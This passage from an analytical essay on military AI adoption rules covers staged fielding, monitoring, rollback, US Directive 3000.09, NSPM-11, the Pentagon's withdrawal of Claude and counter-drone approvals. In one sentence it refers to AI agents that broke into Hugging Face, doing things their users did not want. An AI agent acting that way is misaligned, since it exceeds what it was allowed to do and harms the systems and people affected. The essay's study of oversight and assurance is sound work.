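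The stages for the image-ranking model might be as follows, where a miss is a launcher that the model ranks below the top tenth of the list.

| Stage | What the model does | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Ranks live images while analysts search by hand and don't see the ranking | At most 4 misses in the first 100 launcher images |
| One stretch of border | Sets the reading order, but analysts still read every image | At most 4 misses in the next 100 |
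| Whole border, summer | Sets the order, and analysts read the top half and a daily random sample of the rest | At most 4 misses in 100 launcher images from shadow running in snow |
| Whole border, winter | The same | No further stage without a new assurance case |

Each condition rules out a miss rate of 10% with at least 95% confidence. The model may not choose a target at any stage. For a system that both ranks and acts, the early stages would also require a person to approve every consequential act, such as sending an order or changing a flight plan.

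The commander should set these conditions before she starts, because a unit that has come to like a tool will find reasons to relax them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that staff who check results repeatedly can't treat each check as the only one. Suppose they run a monthly test that would clear a system right at the limit 5% of the time, and widen use as soon as it passes. Over ten months, the chance of clearing that system rises to more than 15%. The commander avoids this by counting exactly 100 images at each stage. The paper also proposes sorting every change by its possible impact before testing. Rewording an output would need a short trial, while giving an agent access to sensitive data would need a longer one and approval from someone more senior.

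*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for limits of this kind. It considers a regulator and a user who is more eager than the regulator to expand a technology, perhaps because others would bear some of the harm. Expansion is irreversible, and both sides learn from use and from the passage of time. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the user can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The user may always expand more slowly than the cap allows. When an eager user does so, it has probably learned something worrying, so the regulator has no reason to make it go faster. A defence ministry and an eager unit fit this description fairly well. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the cap should be for any real system, and it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap.

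Somebody has to monitor the model once it is in use, and Kapusta and colleagues want the monitoring plan written before fielding. The plan should cover the system's performance, signs that its inputs are changing, and reports from its operators. Staff would reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unforeseen risk appears. They would also check that every unit is running the approved version.

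Monitoring depends on good logs. For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says reviewers should be able to verify important claims from recorded evidence rather than from an agent's own explanation. It also warns that logs can leak private information. In an intelligence agency, a record of every question analysts asked would be valuable to a foreign spy, so the logs need to be protected as strongly as the data they describe.

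Rollback means returning to an earlier, safer arrangement. *Governed Capability Evolution* distinguishes three forms: removing the new version immediately, returning it to shadow running, and restricting it to less risky settings. If the ranking model began missing launchers in fog, for example, the commander could restrict it to clear days. She should decide beforehand what triggers each response and who can order it at any hour. Lugo and Davis found that American guidance scatters AI-specific controls across supplementary documents instead of including them in the plans that programme offices must write. They recommend a separate AI branch within the software-buying route.

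### Where staged fielding breaks down

Small trials miss rare failures. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 images and the first stage covers 20,000. The commander has only an 18% chance of seeing it before she widens use. If the whole border then produces a million images a year, she can expect the fault about ten times a year. Some faults can't appear on a small scale, such as the false tracks that Patriot radars operating close together produced in 2003. An enemy who discovers a weakness during the first stage has good reason to save it until the whole border depends on the model.

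People also relax limits over time, often because nothing has gone wrong yet. The space shuttle's booster rockets were designed to keep hot gas away from the rubber seals in their joints. On several flights the gas reached the seals and damaged them, but the shuttles came home and managers gradually came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed on the 25th mission, and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The commander's staff could similarly skip the daily random sample on one busy day, see no harm, and stop taking it within a month. It would help to give the power to relax limits to someone outside the unit, and to return automatically to hand searching whenever the sample is missing.

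The pressure can also come from superiors. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who refuses to see any work that their team has not run through AI at least once. The official reasonably wants people to learn a new skill, but such a rule makes an optional tool compulsory without any new evidence about its reliability.

Once users depend on a system, it is hard to withdraw, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. The Department of Defense faced this problem in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude, the first AI model approved for its classified networks. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to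 stop using it. The model had not failed, but the department had to withdraw it, as it would have had to after discovering a serious fault.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that technicians could swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) described staff who had gone back to tools such as Excel to search large datasets, and others who were slow to comply. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to CBS News, a memo on the removal covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and offered exemptions only for mission-critical activities. The memo indicates how widely the department thought the company's products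 might have spread, but not what they did in those systems.

Accounts conflict on how quickly the Pentagon stopped using Claude. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that Maven, its main platform for intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. Michael was defending a policy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors, so both accounts come at least partly from people with a stake in the matter. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* confirms that use had ended by early October, more than five weeks after the deadline. That delay was tolerable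 in a contract dispute, but even the original six months would have been far too long if the department had been removing a model because it misidentified targets.

Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the department now has contracts with several companies. A second approved model makes it easier to withdraw the first, but testers then have two models to assess, and both may share a fault if their makers trained them on similar data. The commander also needs analysts who can still search by hand. She could test this by switching the ranking off without warning for one day a month and comparing how many launchers they find with and without it. She would lose about 3% of the model's value, but she would learn whether she could still turn the model off without missing too many launchers.

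## Defence rules that require evidence before fielding

The commander can weigh delay against failure for one model, but a department with hundreds of AI projects needs a rule for cases where people disagree about the evidence. One option is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to field a system, and keep it out of service until they show that it is fit for use. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The commander's summer trial did not establish how the model would perform in winter, so under this rule she must keep testing, whereas she could use the model at once if an objector had to prove it unfit.

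The best-known rule of this kind is US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, found that the new version did not radically change the policy.

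### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, while the 2023 text uses only "operator". This probably changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

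A weapon is semi-autonomous only if its operator selects particular targets, such as a specific group of four tanks. If she tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

Both kinds of weapon must go through testing, but only some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The examples below are invented.

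| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that ranks surveillance images | No | It is not a weapon |
| Software that attacks enemy networks by itself | No | The directive does not cover cyber operations |
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision | No | Supervised local defence is exempt |
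| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to jam | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Drone that searches an area and strikes any launcher it finds | Yes | It is autonomous, and no exemption applies |
| The same drone, approved for deserts and now meant for cities | Yes, again | Its intended environment differs substantially |

An essay in War on the Rocks defends the exemption for weapons that protect bases and ships. Such weapons have existed for decades, and the essay argues that ordinary review is enough to keep them safe. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a reason to doubt this. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify for the exemption today, although the directive's testing requirements would still apply.

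The exclusion of systems that are not weapons may matter even more. Software that proposes targets for people to approve can shape a whole bombing campaign without needing senior review. The targeting software that US Central Command used against Iran in 2026 seems to fall into this category, provided people did choose the targets.

### What officials check, and when

A weapon that needs senior review must pass it before formal development and again before fielding. For smaller programmes, formal development starts after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. Engineers can therefore build and try prototypes without senior approval, which answers part of the complaint that early restrictions stop a force from learning.

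Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Their main checks are as follows.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
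| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
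| Correction | No separate check | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review also checks that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop the attack or get an operator's input before continuing.

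Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. The evidence must be in proportion to the consequences of attacking the wrong target, but officials decide how much that is. One official might accept 300 trials without a failure and another might want 30,000, and both could claim to be following the directive.

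The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The definition therefore allows some risk, and a weapon that never fired would not satisfy it.

Later changes to the software need further testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. If a change to the algorithms takes the weapon substantially outside what officials approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again. This requirement is hard to reconcile with replacing models every 30 days, because somebody would have to decide each month whether the new model was different enough to need another review.

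The directive also addresses unexplained behaviour by requiring designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences. Under a strict interpretation, this could exclude most deep neural networks. Under a looser one, engineers could comply by explaining how they trained a network and what data they used, even if they can't explain why it chose a particular target. The looser standard is easier to meet, but a commander would not know from it whether her weapon is responding to launchers or to tyre tracks.

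### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Under the directive, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Many people wrongly assume that the judgment requirement means a person must approve every shot.

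People can exercise judgement long before a weapon fires. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search five square kilometres of empty desert for an hour and allows it to strike any launcher it finds. She doesn't approve each strike, but she has chosen the place, time and type of target, and that may be enough. Those choices would protect bystanders much less over a town, where the drone could mistake a lorry for a launcher. Since the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting, the department has some reason not to fix a single rule. But a vague standard makes it hard to show that anyone has broken it.

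The requirements for controls and training are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off by a clear procedure. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training and teach them the limits of the weapon's autonomy. Training of that kind might have helped the Patriot crews, who had learned to trust the system without learning how it misclassified aircraft. It also partly protects against automation bias.

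In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is more than the directive requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports both that statement and a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The statement and the doctrine are compatible if the official meant current practice and the doctrine refers to future systems. The directive allows either arrangement if the weapon passes any required review.

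### The update due in September 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The department could have finished one without publishing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but not to tell the public. The 2023 version therefore remains the best available guide to the rules.

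Nobody outside the government can say what the update will change. The White House asked for deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for an annual review of the directive. Officials could meet that request by revising a few definitions or by rewriting the whole review process. Tan (2026) favours the smaller change, an update to the definitions, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

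Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. This is a good point, because losing access to an ally's bases or airspace could hurt American forces far more than losing one weapon. It depends on the revision weakening the safeguards, which Gallego could not know in June.

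Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems operating by October 2027. If the update appears late, the command's planners may have to choose weapons before they know which rules will apply.

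### Principles, tenets and the memorandum of 2024

Most military AI is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not govern it. For AI in general, the department relied on a set of principles and a plan to put them into practice. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles:

- Responsible: people use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
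- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its data and design.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The 2023 directive makes consistency with these principles a condition for approving an autonomous weapon that uses AI. The principles have less force elsewhere because they don't specify what evidence would show that a system meets them.

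In 2021 Hicks issued a memo with six tenets for carrying out the principles. They covered governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, how the department buys and maintains AI, its requirements, cooperation with others, and the workforce. A plan published in June 2022 turned the tenets into 64 efforts and assigned them to particular offices. The plan was supposed to give project offices the tools, training and guidance they would need to produce evidence.

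President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of October 2024, applied to intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove human control from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also listed using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike as prohibited, but in effect this rule set a burden of proof, because agencies could go ahead if they had tested the AI rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

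Other uses counted as high-impact, including identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to assess the risks of a high-impact system, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, and monitor it in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements where they would seriously obstruct its work. The commander's ranking model would probably not have counted as high-impact while analysts still read every image, but it might have if she had ordered strikes based mainly on its ranking.

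In June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, and ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems within 90 days. NSPM-11 still requires testing and bans unlawful surveillance, but its public text does not list high-impact uses or mention nuclear weapons. Congress separately made it US policy, in a December 2024 law that still stands, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

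### Britain and NATO

The UK's Ministry of Defence set out its requirements for "dependable" military AI in one document, JSP 936, in November 2024. The requirements apply to all military AI, including image-ranking models as well as missiles, so they cover much that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems and manage safety, security and testing from planning to withdrawal. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

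British policy on weapons is about as vague as American policy. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry also wants the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, but it has said complete transparency about how each system works is neither practicable nor desirable. A British commander could therefore field an opaque model if she had enough other evidence about it.

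Suppliers hold much of that evidence. Powell and Oswald found that British agencies often know less than their suppliers about the AI they buy, and proposed a standard document called a system card. Contracts would require the supplier to fill it in with evidence about the system's performance, security, and legal and ethical compliance, and the agency's own specialists would judge whether the evidence was good enough for the intended use. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which can meet it most easily but also has the most to gain from a favourable answer, so the agency still needs staff who can recognise a weak test.

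NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The next year NATO created a board to turn them into practical standards. NATO can apply the principles to systems it buys for itself, but each member decides how to test its own forces' AI. No NATO body can stop a member from fielding a system.

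In 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven targeting and intelligence software for its headquarters. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, and NATO described it as one of its fastest. Principles of this kind are therefore compatible with quick buying, although the speed does not show how thoroughly the software was tested.

| Document | What it makes binding | Position in December 2026 |
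|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles, 2020 | A condition of approval for autonomous weapons that use AI, and general policy for other systems | Still part of the 2023 directive |
| US tenets, 2021 | Very little, because they are a memo rather than an instruction | Still the basis for official audits in October |
| US implementation plan, 2022 | Tasks for particular offices, with no penalty for missing them | Partly complete |
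| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Testing for the weapons it covers, and two senior approvals for some | Update ordered, no public sign of it |
| NSM-25 and its framework, 2024 | Prohibited uses, and minimum safeguards for high-impact ones | Rescinded |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Governance and assurance across the UK ministry, which reach suppliers through contracts | In force |
| NATO principles, 2021 | A political commitment by members | In force |

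None of these documents is a law. Officials in the United States and Britain must follow their department's directives, but the leaders who issue such rules can rewrite them, as the fate of NSM-25 shows.

### Whether the department did what it planned

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on the American plan on 14 October 2026. According to Military Times, it found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April, almost four years after the department published it. The division that manages responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised.

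A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that closer collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time. The department agreed to give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage.

The count of 29 is a rough measure because it gives a training course the same weight as a major testing tool, and an effort counted as incomplete may be nearly finished or barely begun. The staff shortage is probably more serious. If a project office must prove that its system is fit but can't find anyone to explain what proof is needed, it may wait for months or fill in the forms without learning much about the system.

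GAO also surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in the department. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

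Ten projects are too few to describe the other 290 or more. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%, or roughly 20 to 200 projects out of 300. Auditors usually choose a small sample to cover different kinds of project, and that range would not apply to a sample chosen this way. Each answer also came from one official, who may not have known everything about the project or may have wanted to present it well.

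Some answers are also hard to interpret. A team that has identified risks may be running a dangerous project, or it may have looked harder than the other four. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. Officials on those projects may have had no reason yet to know about monitoring. The survey shows that some project teams had not fully applied the tenets, but it can't show how common this is or whether those systems are unsafe.

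These findings concern the tenets and the plan. They don't show whether officials properly carried out the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and the department has disclosed very little about those reviews.

### Do the rules slow useful systems?

Critics complain that rules like these delay systems that troops need. In January 2026 Hegseth said the Department of Defense worked in staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years". A GAO report on buying AI also lists traditional acquisition timeframes among the difficulties that agencies, including the department, described. Neither measured how much delay comes from requiring evidence.

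There seems to be no published figure for how long the senior review in Directive 3000.09 takes. In 2019 a department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, so the review apparently held up none in its first seven years. It may still have caused delay if engineers avoided designs that would have needed approval. CSIS found widespread confusion about the directive, and a programme manager who wrongly believes that it bans autonomous weapons will never propose one. Records of review times would not include weapons that were never proposed.

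The closest thing to a measurement of delay concerns defences against drones. In an announcement from autumn 2026, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department promises to cut the time for authorising tested systems "from months to days or weeks". A delay of months matters to a base that drones are flying over, but it arises after testing, while officials decide whether a system may connect to networks and operate. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists other obstacles, such as access to radio frequencies and repeated safety reviews of the same system. Removing duplicate paperwork need not reduce the evidence about a system. Many of these defences would also be exempt from senior review, because they protect bases under an operator's supervision.

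Defenders of the directive can reply that it already allows for emergencies. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. If the commander urgently needed an autonomous drone to hunt launchers, she could skip the two rounds of approval, provided that one of those officials requested a waiver and the deputy secretary granted it.

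This reply is only partly convincing, because the waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate requirement for rigorous and realistic testing. If testing takes most of the time, a waiver won't save much. Keeping the testing requirement is probably right, since an emergency doesn't make a weapon more reliable, even though it makes it more valuable. But a force with an urgent need must then either test quickly or break the rule.

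Human Rights Watch has the opposite worry and calls the waiver a significant loophole. The directive doesn't define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the department to announce one. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement could mean either that no proposed weapon had needed the review or that some had received waivers. The public can't tell from the record whether officials use the waiver rarely and carefully or whenever the review is inconvenient.

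The department could resolve much of this dispute by publishing each year the number of reviews and waivers and how long each review took, without naming any weapon. Congress may already have some of these figures, because a law passed in December 2024 requires that it receive regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

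## Defence rules that treat delay as the greater risk

A department can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a system. A staff officer who wanted to keep the commander's ranking model out of use would then need evidence against it, such as snowy images on which it failed.

The best argument for this rule is that officials risk more blame for approving a system than for delaying it. An official who approves a system that later kills someone may face an inquiry, but one who holds up a useful system rarely does, because nobody can name the soldiers it would have saved. If six offices can each stop a project and each has this reason for caution, the project may wait for years without anyone deciding that it should. Making objectors explain themselves helps to correct that. The drawback is that people often can't produce evidence of a fault until they have had time to look for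 it.

### The strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to all American military AI on 9 January 2026, in a strategy from the Department of War (2026), a name the government has also used for the Department of Defense since 2025. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

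He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. If he meant that, he was telling the department to accept models that sometimes do things their users don't want, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did six months later. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices and their plans. If he meant this, he was telling them not to wait until everyone agreed. Elsewhere in the strategy he uses related words only in this second sense. But the sentence comes just before a passage about new AI models, so many readers have good reason to take it in the first sense.

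Hegseth's reasons for haste are that commercial models are improving at unprecedented speed, that the United States has two decades of combat data no rival can copy, and that small teams learn quickly from failures in the field. These reasons suggest that each month of use is valuable, but not that failures will be rare or mild, so they support only half of his comparison between the risks of delay and failure. Delay is probably the greater risk for an assistant that drafts leave forms but not for a nuclear warning system, and his sentence does not distinguish between them.

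The strategy reverses the burden of proof most clearly for data. Any part of the department that refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days.

Hegseth also told that office to arrange with AI companies for the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. Strictly, this doesn't oblige every unit to install a model within 30 days, so a headquarters could wait for its own test results. However, the office also ranks projects by speed and reports the rankings monthly. Because the 30 days start at public release, companies could help by giving military testers a model earlier. Six weeks of early access would more than double the time for testing. Without it, testers may still be finishing their trials when the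 next model arrives.

A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules set by the department rather than by Congress. Hegseth lists testing and certification among possible "blockers", along with slow contracting and hiring. The table gives one interpretation of the scope of the board's power.

| Requirement | Who made it | Could the board waive it? |
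|---|---|---|
| Department-wide manual for testing AI | The department | Yes |
| Senior reviews of some autonomous weapons | The department | Apparently, although Directive 3000.09 leaves waivers to the deputy secretary |
| Security clearance for software | Congress set the duty and the department most of the procedure | Parts of the procedure |
| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | Congress | No |
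| Reports to Congress on autonomous weapons | Congress | No |

The board could do a lot of good by removing duplicate forms. But Hegseth did not say what evidence the board needs before it waives a test, or who accepts the risk afterwards.

He also asked for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, and said that future funding would depend mainly on the last two. None of these directly counts failures. Usage is a particularly weak measure when it is mandatory. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has mandated the use of GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots. If the commander ordered her analysts to open the model's ranking every morning, usage would be perfect even if the model missed every launcher in the snow.

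Hegseth was blunter in a speech at SpaceX that month. According to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department now treated barriers in areas such as testing as operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers". He also redefined "responsible AI" as objectively truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. His definition leaves out reliability and the ability to switch systems off, which are both in the five principles of 2020, although those principles remain in the directive on autonomous weapons.

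### Fast adoption and a duty of assurance

In June 2026 the White House tried to combine speed with assurance in NSPM-11. The memorandum's four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. National security agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". They must also test their AI and assure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

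The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sensibly reads the assurance standard as requiring agencies to test a system before deploying it, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. The memorandum requires testing but does not require it to come first, so an agency could field a model on day 30, finish testing it on day 90, and argue that it had met both duties.

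The White House set deadlines of 90 and 120 days for most of the work. The main deadlines for assurance and buying are listed below.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Would outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 | Probably, though the department need not publish it |
| 3 September | Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Not necessarily |
| 3 September | Add a classified annex | No |
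| 3 September | Plan more computing power and an AI test range | Not necessarily |
| 3 October | Change procurement rules to bring in new models faster | Partly, through contracts |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Only after White House review |
| 3 October | Submit standard test methods | Only after review, and only "where appropriate" |

By early December there seems to have been no public report of the test methods or the updated directive. The testers may still have met their October deadline, which required them to send the methods to the White House but not to publish them. The timetable was awkward because the methods were due on the same day as the faster procurement rules, so agencies had to prepare to buy more quickly before they had a standard way to judge what they bought.

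Kane and Chaudhry call this approach "adopt now, build the necessary systems later". They object that the White House neither named an office responsible for assurance nor directed any money to it. This is mostly fair, although the White House did make the defence secretary (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence responsible for the test methods. It gave nobody the job of checking that a particular model meets the standard, and the test range depends on Congress funding it. Kane and Chaudhry also say that the memorandum requires new models within a month, but that figure comes from Hegseth's strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

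The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objects instead that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). A system could pass every reliability test and still be open to this objection, since reliable surveillance may be more intrusive than unreliable surveillance.

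Some officials have meanwhile kept the burden of checking AI's output on the people who want to use it. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued rules for AI-written software that took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that she classed such code as "unverified input" and required a person to review and approve any AI-written change to functions critical for safety or security. Davies also described AI as a way to deliver software faster, so she evidently saw no conflict between checking the code and delivering it quickly.

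### Approving defences against drones

Hegseth set out the reversed burden in most detail in a 28 September memorandum on defences against drones. Unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases, reportedly sometimes in coordinated swarms. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he required officials to treat any delay in approving defences as an operational risk.

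Suppose the head of an air base wants a jammer that the Navy has already tested. Under the rules described by ExecutiveGov, his request would go through these steps:

1. The approving officials must use the Navy's test results and existing paperwork if he faces the same threat.
2. They may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
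3. Lawyers should generally finish their review within ten days of receiving the information they need.
4. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, the officials issue an interim approval, with conditions or a time limit, and complete the remaining documents later.
5. If they refuse, they must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates American defences against drones.
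6. If they haven't answered within 30 days, he tells Hegseth's office.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Besides supporting discipline, these records could help measure the harm from delay, which is rarely measured. The task force could compare refused requests with what drones later did at the same bases.

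The case for reversing the burden is much stronger here than for AI in general. The threat is already present, so each month of use has high and visible value. The faster approvals are for tested systems, and interim approval with conditions is a form of staged fielding. In its announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the department adds that the memorandum does not change the rules for using these weapons or permit any compromise of public safety.

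Reused test results can miss risks at a new base, though, because two bases can face the same drones in very different surroundings. A jammer that is harmless in a desert could interfere with aircraft landing at a civilian airport near another base, and the Navy's tests might not have covered that. The rule would still work if the official had the time and knowledge to spot the problem, because he could then refuse and give the reason.

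The rule also requires a signed explanation for each refusal, addressed to a task force whose job is to speed things up, while ExecutiveGov's account mentions no similar requirement for approvals. An overworked official could find it easier to approve a doubtful system than to explain his doubts. The department could fix this by requiring a short signed reason for either decision.

The corrected copy also changed the route for legal reviews. The September version gave a deputy general counsel a role in legal support and in a review before fielding. Under the November version, which removed both passages, units are to send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent received no explanation. The general counsel still sees the reviews, but only after they have passed through the task force, which wants quick approval.

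In April 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) announced a study of how far the services had followed the task force's guidance when testing, buying and using these systems.

### Cutting the test office

When objectors bear the burden of proof, they depend on testers for evidence, and the department has cut the number of independent testers. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

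Congress created the office in 1983, after soldiers' rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a service that favours a new weapon can't easily hide a bad test result.

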